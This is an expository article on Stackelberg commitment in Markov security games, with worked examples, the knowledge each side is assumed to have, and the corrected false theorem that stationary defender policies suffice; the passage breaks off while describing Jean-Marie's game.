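# Stackelberg strategies in Markov security games and the information they assume

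## Leaders, followers and Markov games

A Stackelberg strategy is the best strategy for a player to commit to when the other player will learn of the commitment and respond to it. The player who commits is the leader, and the player who responds is the follower. The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who, according to Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, used it to argue that a firm able to fix its output before a rival chooses does better than one that chooses at the same time. Since about 2006, researchers have applied the same reasoning to security, where the leader is a defender, such as an airport police force, and the follower is an attacker who studies the defence before acting.

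Much of the work on security treats a single encounter, with one allocation of guards and one attack, but many conflicts last longer. An intruder who gets into a computer network today starts tomorrow from a better position, and the defender's options change too. Game theorists model such conflicts as Markov games, also called stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). The players in a Markov game interact repeatedly, and their actions determine both the immediate payoffs and the probability of each possible next situation. A Markov security game is a Markov game between a defender and an attacker.

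### The value of commitment

The standard example has two players with two actions each. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) opens with it before turning to Markov games. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
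| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players move at the same time. Whatever the follower does, U gives the leader a payoff one unit higher than D does (1 against 0 if the follower plays L, 3 against 2 if the follower plays R). The follower can work this out, expects U, and plays L for a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so both players get 1. The pair (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

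If the leader commits to D before the follower moves, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. The leader gains by giving up the action that is better in every column, because the follower's choice of column depends on what the leader will do.

The leader's commitment must be binding, and the follower must see it before choosing. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that a leader who merely announces D gains nothing. If the follower settled on R, the leader would rather switch to U and collect 3, so a follower who foresees the switch plays L.

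The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Let p be the probability of U. The follower then expects p from playing L and 1 − p from playing R, so R is the better reply when p is below one half. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which approaches 2.5 as p rises towards one half. Above one half, the follower plays L and the leader's expected payoff falls to p, which is at most 1.

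Committing to a mixture is different from tossing a coin to choose which action to commit to. If the follower saw the result of the toss, the leader would get 1 after U and 2 after D, so no such lottery beats committing to D. A mixture can give the leader more than 2 because the follower knows the odds but not the draw. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the natural setting for this, in which followers can observe the leader's long-run frequencies but not the action on the day. An attacker who has watched an airport for a month may know how often police block each road but not which roads they will block tomorrow.

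At exactly p = 0.5, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays R and 0.5 if the follower plays L, so the figure of 2.5 in the literature depends on a convention for breaking ties. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) compares two such conventions. A best response is any strategy that maximizes the follower's own payoff against the leader's commitment. When the follower has several best responses, it picks the one that is best for the leader in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the one that is worst for the leader in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

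Most authors adopt the strong convention, chiefly because a weak equilibrium may not exist. The two-by-two game has none. Under the weak convention, p = 0.5 yields only 0.5, and every p below one half yields less than a slightly larger p that is still below one half, so the leader can approach 2.5 but has no best commitment. The strong convention makes the optimum well defined. Its usual defence is that the leader loses almost nothing by lowering p slightly, to 0.499 in the example, so that the follower strictly prefers R. That works here, but Guo and colleagues show that in some security games no such small adjustment exists.

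If ties are broken in the leader's favour, being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader. The leader can always commit to its strategy from its most favourable Nash equilibrium, and because the follower's part in that equilibrium is still a best response, the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. Committing to a single action can hurt, since a leader who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses to "paper". In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the best mixed strategy to commit to gives the leader the same value as simultaneous play. Committing to a mixed strategy can therefore improve on simultaneous play only in general-sum games, where payoffs may take any form, such as the game above.

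### Finding the best commitment

When each player has two actions, a little algebra finds the optimum. In larger games, searching a grid of mixtures quickly becomes impractical. With ten leader actions and probabilities in steps of one per cent, the grid has more than four trillion mixtures, and the best of them is still an approximation.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a better method in 2006. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, for which fast algorithms exist. The difficulty with the leader's problem is that the follower's reply jumps as the mixture changes. The method removes the jump by fixing the reply in advance:

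1. Pick one follower action, and consider only the leader mixtures against which that action is a best response. Each requirement that the action pay the follower at least as much as some alternative is a linear inequality in the leader's probabilities.
2. Among those mixtures, find the one with the highest leader payoff, assuming the follower plays the chosen action. This is one linear program.
3. Repeat for every follower action, and keep the mixture with the highest payoff overall.

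The example has two programs, one for each follower reply. For L, the leader maximizes p subject to p ≥ 1 − p, which gives p = 1 and a payoff of 1. For R, the leader maximizes 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p, which gives p = 0.5 and a payoff of 2.5. The second payoff is higher, so the leader chooses p = 0.5. Some follower actions may never be a best response, in which case their programs have no solution and can be ignored. The constraints allow equality, so the method assumes the strong convention on ties.

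Once the follower knows the leader's mixture, it can simply choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so it never needs to randomize. One program per follower action therefore suffices, and the total work grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is harder. Conitzer notes that this problem is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a whole class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. For a single encounter, then, the commitment model is easier to compute than the simultaneous one, and the analyst does not have to choose among several equilibria.

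### One-shot security games

A security game applies this model to guarding targets. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines a game in which the attacker chooses one target from a set to attack, and the defender assigns a limited number of resources, such as patrols or guards, to targets. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is covered when attacked and one for each if it is not. Covering an attacked target always makes the defender better off and the attacker worse off. The payoffs need not be zero-sum, since an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

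The defender commits to a random assignment of resources, such as guards. The attacker's expected payoff depends on the coverage probability of the target it attacks, which is the chance that some resource protects that target. If target t has coverage probability c, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is c times the covered payoff plus (1 − c) times the uncovered payoff, and the defender's is calculated in the same way. The payoffs therefore need only four numbers per target, even when there are very many possible assignments. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) mentions more than 10³³ defender strategies in one model of airport screening.

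Sinha and colleagues give a small example with four targets and two resources, each of which can protect any one target. The last two columns follow from their payoffs and solution.

| Target | Defender's payoff (covered / uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered / uncovered) | Coverage probability | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
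| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.67 |

The solution spreads protection so that the attacker's expected payoff is 0 at every target. This requires covering each target with a probability equal to its uncovered payoff divided by the gap between its uncovered and covered payoffs: 1/2 for target 1, 2/6 for target 2, 4/8 for target 3 and 10/15 for target 4. These probabilities add up to 2, the number of resources available. Target 4 gets the most protection because it is the most attractive to the attacker when uncovered. Covering one target more would mean covering another less, and the attacker would then prefer that other target.

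All the targets are now tied for the attacker. Under the strong convention the attacker chooses target 1 and the defender expects −0.5, but with the same coverage the defender would expect −4.67 if the attacker chose target 4. Ties like this are normal in security games, because a good allocation doesn't waste coverage on targets the attacker would ignore anyway. In this example the defender can break the tie by moving a little coverage from target 1 to the others.

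Resources cannot always move so freely. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so protecting one flight means protecting another on the same tour. Korzhyk and colleagues represent this with schedules, sets of targets that one resource covers together. Suppose the defender has only two feasible assignments, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. Playing each half the time covers target 2 all the time and targets 1 and 3 half the time. The defender can cover target 2 less only by leaving resources idle.

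Researchers cast these problems as Stackelberg games because attackers tend to watch before they strike. A patient attacker can learn the pattern of a defence that runs every day. Randomizing removes predictable gaps, and the defender can use the Stackelberg model to choose how to randomize, given several assumptions about what each side knows. Those assumptions do not always hold. For example, Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker can hardly count undercover officers in advance, and suggest that simultaneous play may then be the better model. They also proved that in one-shot games where every subset of a permissible schedule is also permissible, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. In such games the defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker has been watching.

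Several agencies have used the model. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomizes checkpoints on the roads into the airport. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a scheduler called IRIS since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT to plan random patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

### Markov games and Markov decision processes

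None of these models has a tomorrow that depends on today. A two-player Markov game adds one, and it has five ingredients:

- a set of states, each describing the situation the players are in, such as which machines an intruder controls;
- for each state, a set of actions for the leader and a set for the follower;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), the chance that the next state is s′ when the leader plays a and the follower plays b in state s;
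- payoffs r₁(s, a, b) for the leader and r₂(s, a, b) for the follower, which the players collect in each period;
- a discount factor γ for each player, from 0 up to but not including 1, by which the player multiplies payoffs for each period of delay.

Each player maximizes the expected discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where rₜ is the player's payoff at time t. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the present. Letchford and colleagues use a single discount factor for both players, but the definition also allows a patient defender to face an impatient attacker. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

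A player's plan is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions. For example, a defender with a history-dependent policy can treat an intruder differently depending on how the intruder got in. A Markov game with a single state that ends after one period is a one-shot game like the two-by-two example.

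A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the basic model of planning under uncertainty, with one set of actions and one payoff function r(s, a). Littman states that every Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, and that at least one such policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it chooses each action from the current state alone, without randomness.

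The usual way to find it is value iteration. Let V(s) be the best discounted total that the player can obtain from state s. Start with any guess for V, and then update every state at once:

new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ], where the sum runs over all next states s′.

Each round calculates the payoff for one period and uses the previous guess for the value of all later periods. In a process with one state, one action and a payoff of 1, starting from V = 0 with γ = 0.9, the guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times its starting size, a bound that also appears in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Reducing the error to under 1% of its starting size takes at most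 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. Once V has converged, the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum.

If the leader in a two-player Markov game commits to a stationary policy, the follower faces a Markov decision process whose payoffs and transitions are averaged over the leader's probabilities. The follower can find a best response by value iteration, while the leader has to choose the policy that shapes this process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that the reduction works exactly when the other player's behaviour is stationary, and fails when the other player is still learning.

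State-by-state calculation still works with a second player if the game is zero-sum. In the method Littman describes, the immediate payoffs in each state plus the discounted values of the next states form a one-shot game, which is solved to give the value used in the next round. The estimates converge to the correct values, and a stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to be random. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the first proof that two-player zero-sum games have equilibria in stationary strategies, and Fink with extending the result to general-sum games with any number of players. These results assume that players choose without commitment.

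### One commitment for many states

A small extension of the two-by-two game shows the difficulty with combining the two methods, which would mean solving a one-shot commitment problem in each state by linear programs and linking the states by value iteration. The extension adds an earlier state in which only the follower has a choice. The follower can leave, which ends the game and gives the follower 0.54 and the leader nothing, or enter, which gives neither player anything immediately and leads to the two-by-two game in the next period. Both players have a discount factor of 0.9.

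Working backwards, the leader first solves the two-by-two game alone and commits to the 50/50 mixture, which is worth 2.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. In the first state, that 0.5 is worth only 0.45 to the follower, less than the 0.54 it gets by leaving. The follower therefore leaves, and the leader gets 0.

A leader who plans for both states at once commits to U with probability 0.4 instead. The follower now expects 0.6 in the second state, which is worth 0.54 in the first. It breaks the tie in the leader's favour and enters. The leader gets 2.4 in the second state, worth 2.16 at the start. But once the follower has entered, the leader would rather go back to 50/50, and would also choose 50/50 if the game began in the second state. No single stationary policy is therefore best from both starting states, whereas a Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every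 state.

The leader's probabilities in one state thus affect what the follower does in another, so the current state no longer contains everything the leader's plan must track. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) restores a step-by-step recursion, but only by replacing the original states with an infinite space of "credible sets", each containing the follower's possible situations under a given history of leader decisions. When one commitment has to cover many states and periods, a defender needs to know which policies are best, how to compute them, and how much each side must know for those results to hold.

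## What each side is assumed to know in a Markov security game

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) describes a Markov game in which a defender with one boat patrols Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The game is small enough that we can write out the attacker's whole problem and see where each piece of knowledge enters it.

### A patrol boat in Newark Bay

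The map has five locations, and lines between them mark the moves the boat can make in one period. One is the boat's base, which is worth nothing to an attacker. The two most valuable locations are worth 1 each. The boat cannot go straight from one to the other, so whenever it visits one it leaves the other open to attack.

The state of the game is the boat's current location. In each period the defender picks the boat's next location, and the attacker, who can see where the boat is now, either waits or attacks one location. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues (2012) specify in *Stochastic Stackelberg Games, with Applications to Adversarial Patrolling* that the attack happens at the same time as the boat's next move, so the attacker has to choose before learning where the boat will go.

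If the boat moves to the location under attack, both players get 0. If it moves anywhere else, the attacker gains the location's value and the defender loses the same amount. Either way the game ends, which the model represents as a move to an extra state that the players never leave and where they always get 0. If the attacker waits, both players also get 0, but the game continues from the boat's new location.

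Suppose the defender commits to a stationary policy, and write π(j | s) for the probability that the boat moves from location s to location j. The attacker now faces a Markov decision process. Its states are the boat's locations, its actions are to wait or to attack a location, and the defender's policy determines the odds of the next state. Let H(j) be the value of location j, γ₂ the attacker's discount factor, and V₂(s) the most the attacker can expect when it sees the boat at s. Then

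V₂(s) is the larger of the value of the best immediate attack, maxⱼ (1 − π(j | s)) · H(j), and the value of waiting, γ₂ · Σⱼ π(j | s) · V₂(j), where j ranges over all locations.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. Value iteration solves it. As in any Markov decision process, some best response is stationary and deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by remembering the boat's route.

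A smaller version with only the base and the two top locations, A and B, illustrates the equation. Suppose the boat leaves the base for A or B with probability ½ each. Attacking A immediately succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.5. If the attacker waits, the boat will be at A or B in the next period, and attacking the other location will be worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth γ₂ now, so the attacker is indifferent when γ₂ = 0.5 and waits when γ₂ = 0.9.

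Against the more patient attacker, the defender does better by keeping the boat at the base most of the time. If the boat goes to A and B with probability p each and otherwise stays put, an immediate attack is worth 1 − p. The value W of waiting until the boat leaves satisfies W = 0.9 · [2p + (1 − 2p)W], which gives W = 1.8p / (0.1 + 1.8p). Raising p makes an immediate attack less attractive and waiting more attractive, so the defender's best choice is the p that makes the two equal. That is p ≈ 0.21, where the attacker's expected payoff is about 0.79.

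### Eight assumptions

In a general Markov game the attacker's equation has the same structure:

V₂(s) = the maximum over attacker actions b of Σ π(a | s) · [ r₂(s, a, b) + γ₂ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V₂(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over defender actions a and the second over next states s′. To find the best commitment, the defender solves this equation for each candidate policy and keeps the policy whose best response leaves the defender with the highest payoff. The calculation predicts what a real attacker will do only under the following assumptions.

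1. The attacker knows the defender's policy in every state. The probabilities π(a | s) for the current state appear directly in the equation, and those for every other state enter through V₂(s′). An attacker watching the boat at its base cannot put a value on waiting without knowing what the boat does at A and at B. In a one-shot security game, the attacker needs only the chance that the defender covers each target. Surveillance is the usual justification in both cases, but in a Markov game it takes longer, because the attacker has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each state, including states that seldom occur.

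2. The defender cannot depart from the policy, and the attacker believes this. The equation uses the same π today and in every later period. *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025) makes the condition explicit: the defender announces a policy that is binding and known to the adversary for the entire infinite horizon. A one-shot commitment also has to bind, but only for one draw. A defender in a Markov game has to keep its word after the attacker has already acted on it, as the leader in the earlier two-state example had to once the follower had entered.

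3. Both players see the current state. The policy, the payoffs and the future values all depend on s. A one-shot game has no changing state, so this assumption is new, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose the boat goes from its base to A or B with equal probability and then straight back. It is at each of them a quarter of the time, so an attacker who knows only these averages expects 0.75 from attacking A. An attacker who sees the boat arrive at A knows that it will return to base next, and can attack A or B with certain success. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks*, point out that the one-shot models used by the Coast Guard and other agencies leave this possibility out, although a coast guard ship can be quite easy to see. In a computer network it is often the defender who cannot see the state, since an intruder knows which machines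 it controls and the defender may not.

4. Both players know the transition probabilities. The attacker needs P(s′ | s, a, b) to weigh the future, and the defender needs it to reproduce the attacker's reasoning and to work out its own payoff. A one-shot game ends after one move, so it has no such probabilities. In the boat game they are trivial, because the boat goes wherever the defender sends it. They are harder to pin down in a network. Sengupta, Kambhampati and colleagues (2019), in *General Sum Markov Games for Strategic Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, model an intruder who advances through a cloud network in stages, and use an exploitability score, which rates the difficulty of an attack, to set the probability that each attack succeeds. The model predicts the intruder's choices correctly only if the intruder works with similar odds.

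5. The defender knows the attacker's payoffs and discount factor, r₂ and γ₂. One-shot games need the payoffs too. In a zero-sum game with a common discount factor the defender can read both off its own, but small departures add things to know. Vorobeychik and Singh, for example, also study an attacker who dislikes risk, and the defender then has to know how strongly. The discount factor has no counterpart in a one-shot game, and a wrong guess about it can be costly, as the paragraphs after this list show.

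6. The attacker optimizes exactly over the whole future. This is the maximum in the equation, together with the term V₂(s′). A one-shot attacker also has to optimize, but only by comparing one expected payoff per target. An attacker in a Markov game has to find the values of all states together, because each depends on the others. That is easy for five locations. A network of 20 machines, each either compromised or not, already has more than a million states.

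7. Ties go to the defender. The equation fixes the attacker's value but may leave it with several best actions, and the defender's payoff can depend on which one it takes. In a one-shot game the attacker breaks a single tie. In a Markov game there may be a tie in every state. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, explain why the convention still makes sense: against a stationary policy, the attacker can combine any optimal choice in one state with any optimal choice in another, so it can break all the ties in the defender's favour at once.

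8. If the defender's policy uses history, the defender sees the attacker's past actions. The policy then reads π(a | h) instead of π(a | s), where h is the record of play, and the defender can carry out a plan such as "respond harshly if the attacker did b" only if it can tell that the attacker did b. One-shot games have no past. The boat game needs this assumption only in a trivial sense, because the attacker's one action before the end is to wait, and the defender knows that the attacker has waited because the game is still going. An intruder in a network takes many different actions along the way, and the defender may miss most of them.

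Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions. In some models, the attacker does not know the policy, or one side cannot see the state. In others, the defender knows only the probability of each possible attacker, or the attacker optimizes imperfectly. For example, *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) uses an adjustable parameter to set how rational the follower is.

In the boat game, a defender who misjudges the attacker's patience can double the attacker's payoff. *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, 2013) considers a defender who believes that the attacker is infinitely patient, as earlier patrolling models had assumed. Such an attacker would wait until the boat commits to A or B and then collect 1 from the other. Every policy therefore looks equally good to this defender, including leaving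 the boat at its base forever. If the attacker's discount factor is really 0.5, leaving the boat at its base gives the attacker 1, while sending it to A or B with probability ½ each gives the attacker only 0.5.

The paper describes the ratio between the two policies as unbounded, on the grounds that the target values can be raised. In this example, though, raising them multiplies both figures equally, so the loss grows but the ratio stays at 2. The opposite mistake does less harm here. A defender who plans for a discount factor of 0.5 and meets an attacker with 0.9 concedes 0.9, while the best policy would have conceded 0.79.

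The same cut-down game shows how much the defender's loss can depend on how ties are broken. Let the attacker's discount factor be 0.5 and the defender's 0.1, so that the defender cares mostly about the present. When the boat leaves the base for A or B with equal probability, the attacker is indifferent between attacking now and waiting one period. The defender loses 0.5 on average if the attack is immediate and 0.1 if it comes one period later. Under the strong convention, the attacker waits.

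The defender cannot adjust its strategy to make the attacker strictly prefer to wait. A later attack is worth at most 0.5 to the attacker today, and an immediate attack is always worth at least 0.5, because one boat cannot cover A and B each with probability above ½. The usual justification for the strong convention, that the defender can break the tie by giving up almost nothing, therefore fails in this game. A defender who relies on the convention may lose five times what it expects.

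### What the models let players observe

The main papers differ on what the players see during the game, which is the subject of assumptions 3 and 8. Vorobeychik and Singh let either player's policy depend on the full history, which consists of all past states, both players' past actions and the current state. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, both players see the current state, but each remembers only its own actions and learns of the other's only if the state reveals them.

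In the boat game these two rules are equivalent, because the boat's location reveals the defender's last move and the fact that the game is still going reveals that the attacker waited. The rules differ when the state does not reveal an action. Vorobeychik and Singh give an example in which memory helps the leader, who punishes the follower in the second state for what it did in the first. The state in that example changes in the same way whatever the players do, so a leader who sees only states and its own actions could not tell when to punish.

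Some models assume that only one player sees the state. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Stackelberg Security Games* (2020), both players see all past actions, but only the follower sees the state. In *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021), the leader likewise has only a probability distribution over the states, while the follower knows the true state and the leader's policy.

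Papers also differ on what the follower sees of the leader's current move. Bucarey and colleagues assume that the follower sees the current state and the leader's mixed strategy before responding. They contrast this with an older model that Alj, Breton and Haurie introduced in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (1988), where the follower sees the action itself. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) still uses the older rule, studying Markov games where the follower's policy takes both the state and the leader's action as inputs.

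| Model | Who sees the current state | Past actions a policy can use | What the follower sees of the leader's current move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorobeychik and Singh | both players | both players' | the probabilities |
| *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* | both players | the player's own | the probabilities |
| Bucarey and colleagues | both players | none (stationary policies) | the probabilities |
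| *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Stackelberg Security Games* | the follower only | both players' | the probabilities |
| Dodwadmath and Maghsudi | both players | none | the action itself |

### Seeing the odds or seeing the action

A follower who sees the leader's actual action solves a different equation. In the attacker's equation above, the maximum stands outside the sum over defender actions, because the attacker has to choose one reply to the whole mixture. If the attacker sees the action first, the maximum moves inside:

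V₂(s) = Σ π(a | s) · the maximum over b of [ r₂(s, a, b) + γ₂ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V₂(s′) ].

For any given policy, the attacker's value is at least as high under the second equation as under the first, because an attacker who can tailor its reply to each action can also use the same reply throughout. In the boat game, an attacker who sees the boat set off for A before choosing attacks B and gets 1 immediately. If the boat stays at its base, the attacker can attack either target and get 1. Randomizing therefore doesn't help the defender, since the attacker gets 1 whatever the probabilities. An attacker who knows only the probabilities gets 0.5 or 0.79, depending on its patience.

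The coin toss in the one-shot two-by-two game also showed that a leader whose action is seen can do no better than its best single action. A leader who commits to a single action therefore loses nothing more when the follower sees it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) describes such a case, in which the defender chooses which nodes of a network to protect and the attacker plans a route after learning exactly which ones. Protecting a node changes the attacker's transition probabilities, because reaching that node now means detection and the end of the game. The defender looks for the placement that minimizes the attacker's best chance of success.

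Over several periods, however, the leader can gain from being observed. Letchford and colleagues give a game in which the leader gets nothing if the follower knows only the probabilities of the leader's actions, but gets a payoff close to 1 if the follower learns the action in time to match it. The chance to match persuades the follower to enter a state that it would otherwise avoid, or enter only on terms that leave the leader with nothing. This cannot happen in a one-shot game, because the follower makes no earlier decision that the leader could influence.

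The right equation for a real patrol depends on how quickly an attacker can act on what it sees. If the boat takes an hour to reach A and an attack on B takes ten minutes, an attacker who watches the boat leave effectively sees the defender's action before choosing its own. Slower attacks favour the defender. In Vorobeychik and colleagues' 2013 model, an attack can last several periods, and the defender can stop it by passing through the target at any time before it ends. An attacker who sees the boat's next move must still guess the later ones, so randomizing keeps some of its value.

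## Defences that depend only on the current state

A stationary policy is the easiest commitment to write down because it needs only one set of probabilities for each state. A history-dependent policy may need a different set for every possible history of play, and a game that never ends has infinitely many histories. A defender using a stationary policy also does not need to track the attacker's past actions.

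A 2012 paper included a false theorem that a defender loses nothing by committing to a stationary strategy, one that depends only on the current state. There were good reasons to expect this result, since Markov decision processes have optimal stationary policies and Markov games have stationary Nash equilibria.

### The theorem and its correction

In their 2012 conference paper, Vorobeychik and Singh stated that every discounted Markov game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which both players' policies are stationary. If so, the leader would have no use for memory. They argued that a leader using the best stationary policy could not gain by doing something else for one period and then returning to it. Repeating this argument from a distant date back to the present seemed to show that the leader would do at least as well with the stationary policy as with any other.

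The one-period step fails in the enter-or-leave game from the first section. Once the follower has entered, a leader who can deviate for one period gains by switching to 50/50. Working backwards also fails, because the follower's earlier choice depends on the leader's last move, and a follower who expects 50/50 never enters.

Vorobeychik and Singh originally claimed that stationary policies suffice, but revised their paper after Vincent Conitzer supplied a counterexample. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* (2012), they mark the theorem "FALSE". They explain in a footnote that they had wrongly assumed there is always a single policy that is best for the leader in every state, and had used backward induction although the leader's decisions at different times depend on one another. In the corrected abstract, they write that stationary policies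 do not suffice "except in several very special cases".

A follower who faces a stationary policy still has a stationary, deterministic best response. The paper's algorithms still find the best stationary policy, but it may not be the best policy overall. Designers of earlier patrolling models had assumed without proof that stationary policies were enough. The original paper presented its theorem as the missing proof, and the corrected version drops that claim.

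By December 2012, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues had noticed the problem, remarking in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that the stationary strategies in Vorobeychik and Singh's paper are "generally not optimal". The corrected version of the paper is the one to cite, because the conference publisher's web page still carries the original abstract, which claims that stationary policies suffice, and a US government archive holds the original text with its proof.

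### Conitzer's counterexample

The game has three states, and play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 whatever the players do. It then stays in state 3 forever, where payoffs are zero. In state 1 only the attacker's choice affects the payoffs, and in state 2 only the defender's does. M is a large number and ε is a small one.

| State | Action | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
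| 1 | Attacker plays L | −M | ε |
| 1 | Attacker plays R | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Defender plays U | 0 | −M |
| 2 | Defender plays D | 0 | 0 |

The attacker can do great harm in state 1 for a trivial gain, and the defender can punish it in state 2 without lowering its own payoff. The corrected paper mislabels three of the four state 2 payoffs as state 1 payoffs.

Let M be 1,000, ε be 1 and both discount factors be 0.9. Suppose the defender uses a stationary policy that plays U in state 2 with probability q. The attacker expects 1 − 900q from L and −900q from R. L is better by 1 for every q, since the punishment is equally likely after either action. The attacker therefore plays L, and the defender loses 1,000.

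If the defender instead plays U when the attacker has played L, and D otherwise, L is worth 1 − 900 = −899 to the attacker and R is worth 0. The attacker therefore plays R, and the defender loses nothing and never has to carry out the threat. Even threatening U with a probability of only 1 in 900 would be enough to cancel the attacker's gain of 1. Since M can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how much worse the best stationary policy can be.

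The defender can get the same result without memory if the state records what the attacker did. Suppose state 2 is split into two states, one that follows L and one that follows R. The policy "play U in the first and D in the second" then depends only on the current state, so it is stationary in the enlarged game, and it deters the attacker as before. Any policy with a limited memory can be made stationary in this way, but recording an attacker's last five moves, with ten possible moves each time, can multiply the number of states by 100,000.

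Enlarging the state helps only if the defender can detect what the attacker did, however. A defender who cannot see whether the attacker played L or R cannot tell which of the two new states it is in. In a computer network, for example, the state might be the list of machines that an intruder controls. If the intruder copies a file without leaving a trace, the list stays the same, and the defender has no basis for the punishment.

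A gap as large as Conitzer's may not be common. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* compares a planner that uses history with one that uses only the state, on five small games lasting up to six periods. The two planners did equally well on four, including a patrolling game. The exception was MATCH, which the paper credits to Vorobeychik and Singh. Over three periods the leader got 0 with history and −1,000 without it, and over six periods the gap grew to 2,000. Five short games are a small sample, and two of the four without a gap were fully cooperative, so those two give little evidence about deterrence.

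### Jean-Marie's game

A defender may have to settle for a stationary policy anyway, because it cannot see or store the attacker's past actions. Three facts then apply:

- For each starting state, some stationary policy is best.
- There may be no stationary policy that is best from every starting state at once.
- Even the best stationary policy can be far worse than a history-dependent one, as in Conitzer's game.

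Bucarey and colleagues proved that, for a given starting state, the leader has an optimal policy among those that depend only on the current state. The leader's payoff is continuous in the two players' policies, and the set of policy pairs in which the follower plays a best response is closed and bounded, so the payoff reaches a maximum on that set. The proof relies on the strong convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the follower is often indifferent at the boundary of the set.

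A stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a policy that is best from every starting state, together with the follower's response. Conitzer's game has such an equilibrium, but it is a poor one. Every stationary policy gives the defender −M from state 1 and 0 from the other two states, so they all tie as best from every state. The existence of a stationary equilibrium therefore doesn't show that a stationary policy is good enough.

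Alain Jean-Marie, one of Bucarey's co-authors, presented a game without such an equilibrium in a 2022 seminar. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) describes it in full. The game has two states with identical rules. In each, the defender either tolerates the attacker or expels it. An expelled attacker loses y and moves to the other state, and the defender gets 0. A tolerated attacker can either stay, which gives the defender 1 and the attacker 0, or move to the other state, which gives the defender 0 and the attacker x.

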